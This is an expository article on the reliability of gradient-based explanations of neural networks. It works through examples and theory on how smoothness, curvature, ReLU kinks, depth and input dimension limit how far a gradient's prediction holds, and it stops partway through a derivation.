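# When gradient-based explanations of neural networks can be relied on: the roles of smoothness and input dimension

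## What a gradient explanation claims

A gradient explanation uses derivatives to explain one of a neural network's outputs. A derivative measures how fast the output changes when an input changes very slightly. People use these explanations to find out which parts of a photograph, a sentence or a medical record mattered to a prediction. The result is usually an attribution, a score for each input that is meant to measure how much that input contributed. An attribution drawn as an image is called a saliency map.

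A neural network turns a list of numbers into outputs through many layers of simple arithmetic. The number of inputs is called the input dimension, d. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three brightness values at each pixel, so a network that classifies such images has d = 3,072. A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Below, x is the list of inputs and f(x) is the logit of the class in question.

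Suppose raising the red value of one pixel by 0.001, with the rest of the image unchanged, raises the logit for "cat" by 0.002. The ratio of the change in the logit to the change in the input is 2. The derivative of the logit with respect to that input is the limit of this ratio as the change in the input shrinks to zero. The gradient, written ∇f(x), is the list of these derivatives for all d inputs. A positive entry means that a slight increase in that input raises the logit, and a negative entry means that it lowers the logit.

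### From the gradient to a saliency map

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed using the gradient of a class probability as an explanation. They took the sign of each entry as the direction of an input's influence and its size as the strength. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to a deep image classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They wanted to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on a class score.

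They reasoned from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. In such a model the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the entries of the gradient:

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta$$

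Here δ is a change to the input, and the dot means multiplying each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of δ and adding the results. The approximation is good when δ is small enough, but the threshold depends on the network and does not appear in the formula.

Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, finds all 3,072 entries of the gradient in one backward pass, which is faster than nudging the inputs one at a time. Each layer has a known formula for how quickly its outputs change as its inputs change. The computer starts at the logit and works back towards the inputs, multiplying these rates layer by layer and adding up the contributions from every route by which an input reaches the output.

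To draw the map, Simonyan and colleagues dropped the sign of each entry and kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) capped the values at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels have gradients so much larger than the rest that the picture can come out almost entirely black. So a saliency map shows where the logit is sensitive but not in which direction, and its contrast depends partly on how it was drawn.

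### Two attributions worked by hand

Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, discuss a network with two inputs that simplifies, as long as neither input is negative, to

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 1)$$

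If this formula is the whole model and the input is (3, 1), the sum inside the unit is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, which is positive, so the output is 1. To find the gradient, we work backwards from the output. The unit is on, so it passes changes through at a rate of 1. The sum changes at a rate of 1 with x₁ and −1 with x₂, so the gradient is (1, −1). If the sum were negative, the unit would be off and both entries of the gradient would be zero.

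Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its input:

$$\mathrm{GI}_i(x) = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The symbol ∂f/∂xᵢ is the derivative of the output f with respect to input number i. Multiplying it by xᵢ gives the input's score, which in a linear model is exactly what the input adds to the output. In the example, the scores are 3 × 1 = 3 for x₁ and 1 × (−1) = −1 for x₂. They add up to 2, although the output is 1. The difference comes from the constant −1 inside the unit, which belongs to neither input. Sarpong and Commey (2026) state in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the scores add up correctly only for a linear f. That is slightly too strict, since they also do so in any ReLU network without such constants, where doubling every input doubles the output. Another defect is that an input whose value is zero always scores zero. Smilkov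 and colleagues point out that if black has the value 0, the map for a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball.

Integrated Gradients replaces the gradient at the input with an average of gradients along a straight path. The path starts from a reference input x′, the baseline, which for images is often all black:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

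The integral averages the gradient as α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the input). With (0, 0) as the baseline, the points on the path are (3α, α), and the sum inside the unit is 2α − 1. The unit is off until the midpoint, so the gradient is (0, 0) on the first half of the path and (1, −1) on the second. The average gradient is therefore (0.5, −0.5), and multiplying it by the changes in the two inputs, 3 and 1, gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5.

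These add up to 1, the difference between the network's outputs at the input and at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness and show that it holds in general. In practice a computer averages over a finite number of points, and they found that 20 to 300 points are enough to bring the total within 5% of that difference.

Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input because the gradient at the input alone can be zero even when the input clearly matters. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, even though the move from 0 to 2 accounts for the entire output. With a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives x a score of 1.

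However, the scores depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each input scores 0.5, while with a baseline of (1, 0), the scores are 0 and 1. Both results are correct for their baselines. Completeness also fixes only the sum of the scores, so an input's score can differ from the effect of changing that input alone. In the ReLU example, x₂ scores −0.5, but setting it to zero raises the output by 1.

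### How quickly the output and the gradient can change

Two numbers describe how rapidly a model varies. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest rate at which the output can change per unit of change in the input, and the curvature bound K is the largest rate at which the gradient can change. In symbols, they are the smallest numbers for which

$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le L\,\|x-y\| \quad\text{and}\quad \|\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(y)\| \le K\,\|x-y\|$$

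hold for every pair of inputs x and y in the region of interest. The double bars mean ordinary straight-line length: square the entries, add them and take the square root.

For gradient explanations, "smooth" means that K is small, which is easy to confuse with L being small. A linear model with enormous weights has a large L, but its gradient is the same everywhere, so K is zero and the gradient describes the model perfectly at any distance. For f = x₁x₂, the gradient is (x₂, x₁). A step of any length changes the gradient by exactly that length, so K is 1, while L grows with the size of the region.

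ReLU networks are an awkward case because they are piecewise linear. Each unit is either on or off, and as long as no unit switches, the whole network is one linear function. The input space therefore divides into flat-sided regions, each with its own linear function and constant gradient. Where two regions meet, the output is continuous but the gradient generally jumps.

In the two-input example, the border is the line x₁ − x₂ = 1. The gradient is (1, −1) on one side and (0, 0) on the other. The Lipschitz constant is the length of (1, −1), about 1.41. Two points on opposite sides of the border can be arbitrarily close together, but their gradients still differ by about 1.41. No finite K therefore holds for all such pairs, even though K is zero within each region.

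The derivative does not exist on the border itself, so software fills in a value by convention. This seldom matters for a single input, but it can matter when gradients are averaged along a path, because the path can run along a border. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that path averages need a gradient that exists and is continuous, which ReLU and maximum functions do not guarantee. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has no gradient at any point on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

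In a large network the borders can be dense enough to see in the derivatives. Smilkov and colleagues took a photograph, added noise too faint for a person to notice, and moved in a straight line from the clean image to the noisy one. The network classified every image on the way correctly. The derivatives for the red, green and blue values of a single pixel nevertheless changed significantly, measured against the largest entry in the gradient. They concluded that the gradient at any one point means less than a local average, and proposed SmoothGrad, the average of the gradients at n noisy copies of the input:

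$$\mathrm{SG}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla f(x+\varepsilon_k)$$

Each εₖ is a fresh draw of Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ. "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" settles on a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and reports little change in the maps beyond 50 copies. The maps were judged by eye because there was no correct map to compare them with.

Sarpong and Commey show that when SmoothGrad averages the signed gradients over many noisy copies of an input, the result is the exact gradient of the model blurred with the same noise. In the two-input example, with σ = 1, the unit is on for about 76% of the noisy copies of (3, 1), so SmoothGrad gives roughly (0.76, −0.76), while the true gradient is (1, −1). Averaging the gradients without their signs does not give the gradient of any blurred model.

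### Two meanings of "black box"

Writers on explanation often say that they want to open a black box. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the term both for a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and for one that is proprietary. Auditors use it more narrowly, to describe access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), black-box access lets a person submit inputs and look at the outputs, whereas white-box access includes the weights, internal activations and gradients. A network whose weights anyone can download may therefore offer full white-box access and still be a black box in Rudin's first sense, because no human can comprehend it.

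A gradient explanation describes the particular network it is computed from. The backward pass requires the weights, or at least what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, which lets an outsider run computations on a model without copying it. Someone who can only query the model has to estimate the derivatives from many queries or explain a substitute. For classifiers that return only a label, Baehrens and colleagues fitted a smooth substitute to the labels and differentiated that. Their best substitute had an error of 3% on a standard set of 150 iris flowers. But two models can agree on nearly every label and still have quite different gradients, so strictly, the explanation describes only the substitute.

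### A derivative, a prediction or an answer

People may want a gradient explanation to give the correct derivative. It nearly always does, because backpropagation is exact up to rounding error wherever the derivative exists.

They may instead want to know how the output would change if an input changed by a practical amount. At (3, 1), the example network has a derivative of 1 with respect to x₁. If x₁ falls by 0.5, the gradient predicts that the output will fall by 0.5, and it does. If x₁ falls by 2, the gradient predicts a fall of 2, but the output falls by only 1 because the unit switches off halfway through the change. Local fidelity is how well the gradient predicts the actual change in output over a stated range of input changes. It fails for the larger change here, even though the derivative at (3, 1) is correct.

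A user may instead have an end-task, a specific question such as whether a classifier relies on a watermark in the corner of its training photographs. Even an accurate prediction for each pixel may not answer that question, because a watermark covers many pixels at once and the user still has to turn a picture into a yes or no. In Rudin's example, the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute" on the same photograph. Such a map may show where the network is sensitive without showing what the network does with those pixels.

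Success at one end-task also does not carry over to the next. Simonyan and colleagues combined their maps with a colour-based method of outlining objects and entered the result in a 2013 contest for locating objects in photographs. Its error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network had not been trained on object positions. This is good evidence that the maps help to find objects, but the contest did not test whether the network would change its answer if the object were removed.

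A saliency map is exact only for vanishingly small changes to the input, but people usually use it to predict the effect of larger changes, such as removing a watermark or replacing a word. Whether it can do so depends on how far from the input the gradient still describes the model. Smoothness matters because K limits how fast the gradient can change. Dimension matters because small changes to many input values add up. Altering each of 3,072 values by 0.01 moves the image a distance of about 0.55, some 55 times as far as altering one of them by that amount.

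## Theory: how smoothness limits the reach of a gradient

When an input changes by a practical amount, the error in the gradient's prediction comes from how much the gradient varies between the old input and the new one. The curvature bound K limits this variation, and therefore the error.

### The error bound

Move in a straight line from x to x + δ. When a fraction t of the move is complete, the output is changing at the rate ∇f(x + tδ)·δ. Adding up these rates over the whole move gives the actual change:

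$$f(x+\delta)-f(x)=\int_0^1 \nabla f(x+t\delta)\cdot\delta\,dt$$

A gradient explanation uses the starting rate, ∇f(x)·δ, for the entire move. Its error is the accumulated difference between the two rates:

$$\int_0^1 \big(\nabla f(x+t\delta)-\nabla f(x)\big)\cdot\delta\,dt$$

At fraction t the input has moved a distance of t‖δ‖, so the gradient has changed by at most Kt‖δ‖. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so the quantity inside the integral is at most Kt‖δ‖². Since t averages one half over the move,

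$$\big|f(x+\delta)-f(x)-\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta\big|\le \frac{K}{2}\,\|\delta\|^2$$

Some functions reach this bound. For f = x₁x₂, where K is 1, moving from (1, 1) to (2, 2) raises the output by 3, from 1 to 4. The gradient at the start is (1, 1), which predicts a rise of 2, so the error is 1. The squared length of the move is 2, so the bound, K/2 times the squared length, is also 1.

The bound depends on the squared length of the change, which adds up over all the inputs that change. Halving the change halves the predicted effect but cuts the bound to a quarter, so the relative error shrinks too. For a move of length r in the direction of the gradient, the predicted change is r‖∇f(x)‖, and the error as a share of it is at most

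$$\frac{K\,r}{2\,\|\nabla f(x)\|}$$

To guarantee an error below 10% of the predicted change when moving along the gradient, the distance r has to be less than 0.2‖∇f(x)‖/K. In other directions, the predicted change is smaller but the error bound is the same, so the guarantee holds over a shorter distance.

The reach therefore depends on K relative to the length of the gradient. Multiplying a logit by 10 multiplies both by 10 and leaves the reach unchanged. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) measures a local version of this ratio, called normalised curvature, which is the size of the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) divided by the size of the gradient. Normalised curvature was similar on training and test data, but the size of the Hessian alone was not.

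The gradient's reach is easier to picture in a ReLU network. For the two-input network ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1), the nearest point to (3, 1) at which the unit switches off is about 0.71 away, and the gradient exactly predicts the change in output for any shorter move. A longer move δ may cross the border where the unit switches off, and no finite K holds there. The Lipschitz constant L still limits the actual and predicted changes in output to L‖δ‖ each, so the error is at most 2L‖δ‖, but this bound can be larger than the predicted change.

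The second derivatives at the input also don't show whether a border is near. Najafi, Luo and Liu (2025) point out in *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* that these derivatives are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, and they temporarily replace each ReLU with a smooth function to get usable values.

For a real network, K is usually unknown. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) assume that L and K are finite to prove that their attribution method is stable. But they describe both constants as generally intractable for deep networks, and they tune the method by experiment instead. The bound therefore explains why gradients fail at a distance, but it can seldom be used to show that a particular explanation is safe to use.

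### A correct derivative that misleads

Consider a function of one input that rises steadily with a faint ripple on top:

$$f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x)$$

The output always stays within 0.01 of x, so a plot between 0 and 1 looks like a straight line with a slope of 1. But its derivative is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which oscillates between −9 and 11 and repeats every 0.0063 units of x. The second derivative reaches 10,000, so K = 10,000.

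At x = 0 the derivative is 11. The table compares its predictions with what happens when x rises by different amounts.

| Rise in x | Predicted change | Actual change | Largest error the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.00005 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.0094 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.0046 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.495 | 1,250 |

The prediction is good for a step of 0.0001 but wrong by a factor of 11 for a step of 0.5. It is worse at x = 0.00314, where the derivative is −9. Based on that derivative, raising x by 0.5 should lower the output by 4.5, but the output rises by about 0.5. The derivative is negative at about 47% of all inputs, even though raising x by more than 0.02 always raises the output.

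These derivatives describe the ripple, but a user who wants to know the effect of a practical change needs the slope of the underlying line. Averaging the derivative over many ripples would recover that slope.

Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, use a similar rippled function to show that a formally correct gradient can be of little use for optimisation. They also found such ripples in a simulated walking robot when they varied the controller's parameters and plotted the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. The curve was smooth when the simulation ran for a few steps but became extremely sensitive to the parameters when it ran for more. Backpropagation through a simulation multiplies together one matrix of derivatives per step, and if those matrices tend to enlarge changes, the product grows exponentially with the number of steps. These derivatives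 were with respect to parameters rather than inputs, but a deep network multiplies derivatives from layer to layer in the same way.

### Shattered gradients

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, investigated why very deep networks are hard to train. They showed that deep ReLU networks with random weights have gradients that vary rapidly with the input, even without a deliberately added ripple. To isolate the effect, they built a network with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer. They drew the weights at random, as at the start of training, and computed the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

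With a single hidden layer, the derivative wanders like a random walk. As x increases, it passes the threshold of one unit after another, and each unit that switches on adds a random weight to the derivative. Neighbouring inputs share nearly all their active units, so their derivatives are close. With 24 layers, the plot looks like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before, even though neighbouring inputs are only about 0.016 apart.

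Counting paths explains this. A path runs from the input to the output through one unit in each layer. Each path whose units are all on contributes the product of its weights, and the gradient is the sum of these contributions. Because the weights are independent and average zero, the contributions of different paths are uncorrelated. The gradients at two inputs can therefore be correlated only through paths whose units are all on for both inputs.

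Suppose that each of n layers has N units. Suppose also that half of the units in a layer are on for any one input and a quarter are on for both of two inputs, as if coin flips had decided. Then (N/2)ⁿ paths are on for one input and (N/4)ⁿ for both. A common way of drawing the starting weights gives them a variance of 2/N, so each path's product has a variance of (2/N)ⁿ. Multiplying the number of paths by this variance gives

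$$\text{variance}=\Big(\frac N2\Big)^n\Big(\frac 2N\Big)^n=1,\qquad \text{covariance}=\Big(\frac N4\Big)^n\Big(\frac 2N\Big)^n=\frac1{2^n}$$

The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, or 1/2ⁿ. Each additional layer halves it, and at 24 layers it is about 0.00000006.

Many networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that a signal can bypass the layer. The signal can do this for both inputs, whichever units are on. Each layer then multiplies the variance by 1 + 1 and the covariance by 1 + ½, so the correlation after n layers is (3/4)ⁿ. At 24 layers the correlation is about 0.001, which is far higher than in a plain network, but it still declines exponentially with depth.

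Batch normalisation, which rescales the values entering each layer to a standard spread, has a much larger effect. In a network with skip connections, the running total grows from layer to layer while each new contribution stays the same size, so later layers change the gradient proportionally less. Designers can also multiply every contribution by a small factor, c. For large n, the correlation then falls only in proportion to 1/(c√n). For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues give a typical correlation of 0.7 with c = 0.1 and 0.1 with c = 1. In a plain network of that depth, the correlation is indistinguishable from zero.

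The coin-flip assumption fails for nearly identical inputs, because they switch on nearly the same units. So 1/2ⁿ describes typical pairs of inputs, and only the plots show how fast the correlation disappears between neighbours. The assumption also depends on normalisation. In a plain 50-layer network without it, the units in the last layer were either always on or always off, and a unit that is always on is linear. With batch normalisation, units switched on as often as coin flips would predict, on average. Batch normalisation therefore makes the coin-flip result apply to plain networks, but in networks with skip connections it keeps gradients correlated.

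Balduzzi and colleagues found the same pattern in convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, using photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. The similarities between the gradients for different photographs faded quickly with depth in plain networks, but were still visible at 50 layers in networks with skip connections. The researchers also chose starting weights that made a network exactly linear before training. With these weights, plain networks of up to 198 layers trained about as well as networks with skip connections, which is good evidence that shattering is an obstacle to training.

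### What training changes

The path-counting results hold at initialisation, but people explain networks after training. Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training but did not measure whether it does. Myana and colleagues go further than this 2017 analysis by citing it as one reason why the gradients of trained models are irregular.

The closest measurements on trained networks are counts of the flat-sided regions within which a ReLU network is linear. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) reports exact counts along straight lines through the input space during training. The number first fell and then rose, staying close to the number of units in the network throughout. The distance from a sample point to the nearest region border grew quickly and then shrank more slowly. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*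 (2020) found the same rise and fall in distance for a two-class model trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data).

Very long training may have a stronger effect. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) reports that in one experiment, the number of regions near the training data dropped rather suddenly in the last phase of training, just as the model became more robust to small, deliberately chosen input changes.

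These counts show that ordinary training leaves many kinks in place, but they don't measure how far the gradient jumps at each one. Gradients could be less reliable in a network with a few large jumps than in one with many tiny jumps. No published work appears to have directly repeated the 2017 correlation measurement on trained networks.

One result on depth suggests that the random-weight theory exaggerates the problem. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained plain convolutional networks on four sets of images and measured how fine-grained the gradient maps were. Depth had little effect, whereas the theory predicts that the correlation halves with every layer. But path counting compares the gradients at two inputs, while the grain of a map depends on how the gradient varies from one pixel to the next within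 a single image. Mehrpanah and colleagues connect the two measurements with a theorem for data in which neighbouring pixels are similar, but they advise caution about its assumptions, particularly regarding depth.

### Why saliency maps look noisy

The same distinction matters for the speckled look of most raw saliency maps. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) describe three earlier explanations and complain that nobody had tested them rigorously. The first is that the network's function has kinks, so its derivative fluctuates meaninglessly from one input to the next. Smilkov and colleagues saw this when they moved gradually from a clean photograph to a slightly noisy one. The second is saturation, the levelling-off that Integrated Gradients was designed to handle. Saturation better explains why maps miss important features than why they highlight unimportant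 ones. The third is that the speckle is truthful, and the network really does respond to scattered pixels.

Kim and colleagues tested the last of these by replacing the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10-by-10 patch of random pixels and training a network on the result. The patch carried no information about the class, and the network's accuracy hardly changed. The saliency maps were still clearly nonzero on the patch, so the researchers concluded that such maps can be untruthful.

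That conclusion is too strong if "truthful" means that the derivative correctly describes the network. In their comparison of attribution methods, Kim and colleagues used the same patch in every image, so training did not constrain how the network would respond if those pixels changed. The network may well respond to such changes, in which case the gradient is correct. The experiment does show that a bright area on a saliency map need not contain anything useful for the task.

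Their own explanation is that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features, which pass through ReLU units and produce nonzero gradients. They blanked out parts of the internal layers for 100 images and found that removing the object affected the decision much more than removing the background. Yet the filters seemed to pass on object and background features about equally often. They judged this by eye and left measuring it for later, so the evidence for their explanation is incomplete.

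Some of the speckle comes from the way networks shrink images. A stride-2 convolution moves a small filter across the image two pixels at a time. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a 2-by-2 filter with three weights of 1 and one of −1. If the output is the sum of all the filter's results, each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight, so its derivative is either 1 or −1, and the map is a regular pattern of dots. But this function is linear, so K is zero and the gradient exactly predicts the effect of a change of any size. A grainy map therefore doesn't prove that the gradient has a short reach.

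Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small group, has a similar effect because the whole gradient flows back to that value and none to its neighbours. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) found much more fine-grained variation in the gradients of networks with max-pooling than in those of networks that average each group. It also tested whether this variation helps to predict the output after a small change. Removing the variation raised the prediction error less than the control conditions did, so much of it seems to contribute little to the prediction.

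These explanations are less opposed than they look. In the ripple example, a derivative of −9 accurately describes the effect of a step of 0.0001 but is a meaningless fluctuation for a step of 0.5. Whether speckle in a map is noise or information likewise depends on the size of the change the user has in mind, so the user can't tell from the map alone.

### What smooth activations change

Most of this theory concerns ReLU, but many current models use smoother functions. *Expanded Gating Ranges Improve Activation Functions* (2024) calls two of them, GELU and SiLU, the state of the art. GELU multiplies its input z by Φ(z), the probability that a normally distributed random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is less than z. SiLU multiplies z by a different S-shaped function that also rises from 0 to 1. Both resemble ReLU when z is far from zero and bend gradually near zero. *Gaussian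 Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) presents GELU as a way to smooth ReLU.

These functions have no kinks. If the rest of the network is also smooth, the gradient exists everywhere and changes continuously. K is then finite over any bounded region, though it can still be very large.

*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) ranks activation functions by their largest second derivative and puts GELU, at about 0.8, above SiLU, at about 0.5. Large weights can make these values much larger. If a unit first multiplies its input by a weight w, its second derivative with respect to that input grows by a factor of w². A weight of 100 turns 0.8 into 8,000, close to the K of the ripple example. Dividing the unit's output by 100 gives a curve that stays within 0.002 of ReLU everywhere, so a network with smooth units can approximate a kink as closely as its weights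 allow.

Depth adds to this. For a function u applied to the output of an earlier function v, the second derivative is

$$\big(u(v(x))\big)''=u''(v(x))\,\big(v'(x)\big)^2+u'(v(x))\,v''(x)$$

The first term multiplies the curvature of the later layer by the square of the combined slope of the layers before it. If ten earlier layers each double a small change, their combined slope is 1,024, so the term multiplies the later layer's curvature by 1,024², or about a million.

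K also has a lower limit when the explained output is a softmax probability, because a probability must stay between 0 and 1. Suppose its gradient at some input has length g. By the error bound, moving a distance of g/K along the gradient raises the probability by at least g²/(2K), and moving the same distance the other way lowers it by at least as much. Together, these changes cannot exceed 1, so K is at least g². If g is 10, K is at least 100, and the error bound cannot guarantee accuracy to within 10% over more than 0.02 units. This limit does not apply to logits, which have no fixed range.

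Experiments also show that smooth units alone do not produce well-behaved gradients. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) examined Swin-B, an image classifier with smooth activations. After ordinary training, the gradient of its loss with respect to the image still looked like noise, and the absolute values of the gradient's entries summed to 3,892 on average. After adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to raise the model's error, the sum was about 37 for the same architecture, and the gradient resembled the outlines of the photograph. These figures measure the size of the gradient rather than K, but they show how much the gradient depends on training.

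Smooth activations make it easier to train a network to have small gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained versions of the ResNet-50 image classifier with different activation functions, penalizing the size of each network's gradient. They then attacked the networks by changing each pixel value by at most 4/255. The ReLU version classified only 7% of the attacked images correctly, against 30% for GELU and 31% for SiLU. Reducing the penalty requires differentiating the gradient, and in a ReLU network that derivative misses the gradient's jumps at the kinks. With adversarial training, which needs no such derivative, the three versions scored between 32% and 33%.

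Architecture may matter more than the activation function. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that networks trained with a smoothed ReLU gave less grainy maps than networks trained with the standard ReLU. In vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, various attribution methods gave maps with nearly the same grain as the raw gradient. After comparing a ReLU transformer with a GELU one, the researchers attributed this consistency more to the transformer design than to the activation.

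## Theory: how input dimension changes the gradient and the cost of measuring it

The error in a gradient's prediction can grow with the squared length of the change to the input, and when every value changes by the same amount, that length grows with the number of values. Changing every value by 0.01 moves a 32 by 32 colour image by 0.55 and a 256 by 256 colour image, which has 196,608 values, by 4.4. The number of inputs also affects the size of the gradient's entries and how much computation it takes to estimate them.

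### One neuron with many inputs

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) proposes an explanation for why tiny, deliberately chosen changes fool image classifiers more easily as the images get larger. It starts with a single neuron whose output is a weighted sum of d inputs, so the gradient of that output is the list of weights.

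Before training, engineers usually draw such weights at random with an average of zero and a variance of 1/d. This keeps the output at about the same size however many inputs there are. A typical weight then has size 1/√d, and the rest follows by adding up d of them:

$$\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|\approx\frac1{\sqrt d},\qquad \|\nabla f\|\approx\sqrt{d\cdot\frac1d}=1,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^d\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|\approx d\cdot\frac1{\sqrt d}=\sqrt d$$

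So the individual entries shrink as d grows, the length of the gradient stays the same, and the sum of the absolute values grows.

Suppose every input changes by 0.01. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel and the output typically changes by about 0.01, regardless of d. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the contributions add up and the output rises by about 0.01√d, which is roughly 0.55 for the small image and 4.4 for the large one. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier predicted growth in proportion to d because they did not account for weights getting smaller as d grows.

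In a saliency map, each pixel's score therefore describes a smaller effect as the resolution increases. A typical score at 256 × 256 pixels is an eighth of its size at 32 × 32. The large effects come from many pixels changing together, and a ranking of single pixels does not show them.

### From one neuron to a deep network

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extended the result to deep ReLU networks by counting paths, as Balduzzi and colleagues had done for shattered gradients. Suppose the hidden layers have N₁, N₂, …, Nₘ units. The number of paths from one input to a logit is the product of these numbers. With the weight variance from that argument and half of the ReLUs on, every step along a path contributes a factor of 1 over the number of inputs to its unit. The average squared derivative is therefore

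$$\underbrace{N_1N_2\cdots N_m}_{\text{paths}}\times\frac1d\cdot\frac1{N_1}\cdot\frac1{N_2}\cdots\frac1{N_m}=\frac1d$$

The layer sizes cancel, leaving the same 1/d as for the single neuron.

A random walk gives the result for other wiring patterns. The walk starts at the logit and moves backwards, choosing one of the current unit's inputs at random at each step. The probability of following a given path equals that path's contribution to the average squared length of the gradient. Since the walk must end at some input, the probabilities add up to 1, so the squared length averages 1 whatever the wiring. If the wiring is also symmetric across inputs, as it nearly is in a convolutional network, each input contributes 1/d of this average.

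The proof assumes random, independent weights with this particular variance, so it applies only before training. It does not cover skip connections or average pooling, which replaces a small group of values with their mean, because pooling weights are fixed and smaller than the random ones. In theory, each pooling layer that averages groups of four values halves the length of the gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that trained networks with average pooling were harder to fool than networks with max-pooling or strided convolutions, but the benefit was smaller than predicted. After training, the average-pooling networks' gradients were about ten times as large as the theory implied.

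### Enlarged images and trained networks

To test whether the trend holds after training, the researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying neighbouring pixels. This raises d from 3,072 to 196,608 without adding information. The theory predicts that the sum of the absolute gradient entries will grow by a factor of √64, or 8.

The convolutional networks trained at each image size had the same number of parameters, and their filters were spread out to cover similar parts of the image. After ordinary training, the sum of the absolute entries of the loss gradient, measured on held-out test images, still grew in proportion to √d. Attacks that changed each value by at most 0.08% of the pixel range also succeeded more often on larger images, although accuracy on unaltered images was the same at every size.

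A network could have avoided this growth by averaging the 64 copies of each original pixel and treating the result as a small image. The derivative for each copy would then be 1/64 of the derivative for the original pixel, and the sum over all the copies would be unchanged. The trained networks evidently did not do this. As the researchers strengthened adversarial training, the dependence on d weakened and eventually disappeared, as if the network had first shrunk the images back to their original size. However, accuracy began to fall at about the strength at which the dependence disappeared.

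Copying pixels is an artificial test, so the researchers also took about 80,000 ImageNet photographs, each 256 pixels a side, and shrank them to smaller sizes. Vulnerability depended on dimension in much the same way. The extra pixels in the larger photographs carried real information, and adversarial training gave a better balance between accuracy and vulnerability on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones.

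After about 50 epochs, the sum of the gradient's absolute entries kept falling on the training images and no longer depended on d, even without adversarial training. On the test images, the sum rose and scaled with √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training images, networks tend to return to the gradient properties they had at initialisation.

Part of this gap may come from the loss, though, because its gradient shrinks when the network is confident and correct, as it usually is on training images. The gap is therefore weaker evidence about logit gradients, which most saliency maps use. Still, checking an explanation method only on training images may give an unrepresentative result.

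In this experiment, the gradients at the largest test images were on average only half the size of those between the images and their attacked versions. The gradient at an image thus predicted only about half of the rise in the loss, even though the attack changed no value by more than 0.08% of the pixel range. This is a demanding test of local fidelity, because the attack searches for the largest possible rise and the loss is curved even when the logits are not.

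### Combining dimension with curvature

A change of size s in each of d inputs has a squared length of s²d. Inserting this into the Taylor bound gives

$$\text{error}\le\frac{K s^2 d}{2},\qquad \text{typical first-order effect}\approx s\,\|\nabla f(x)\|$$

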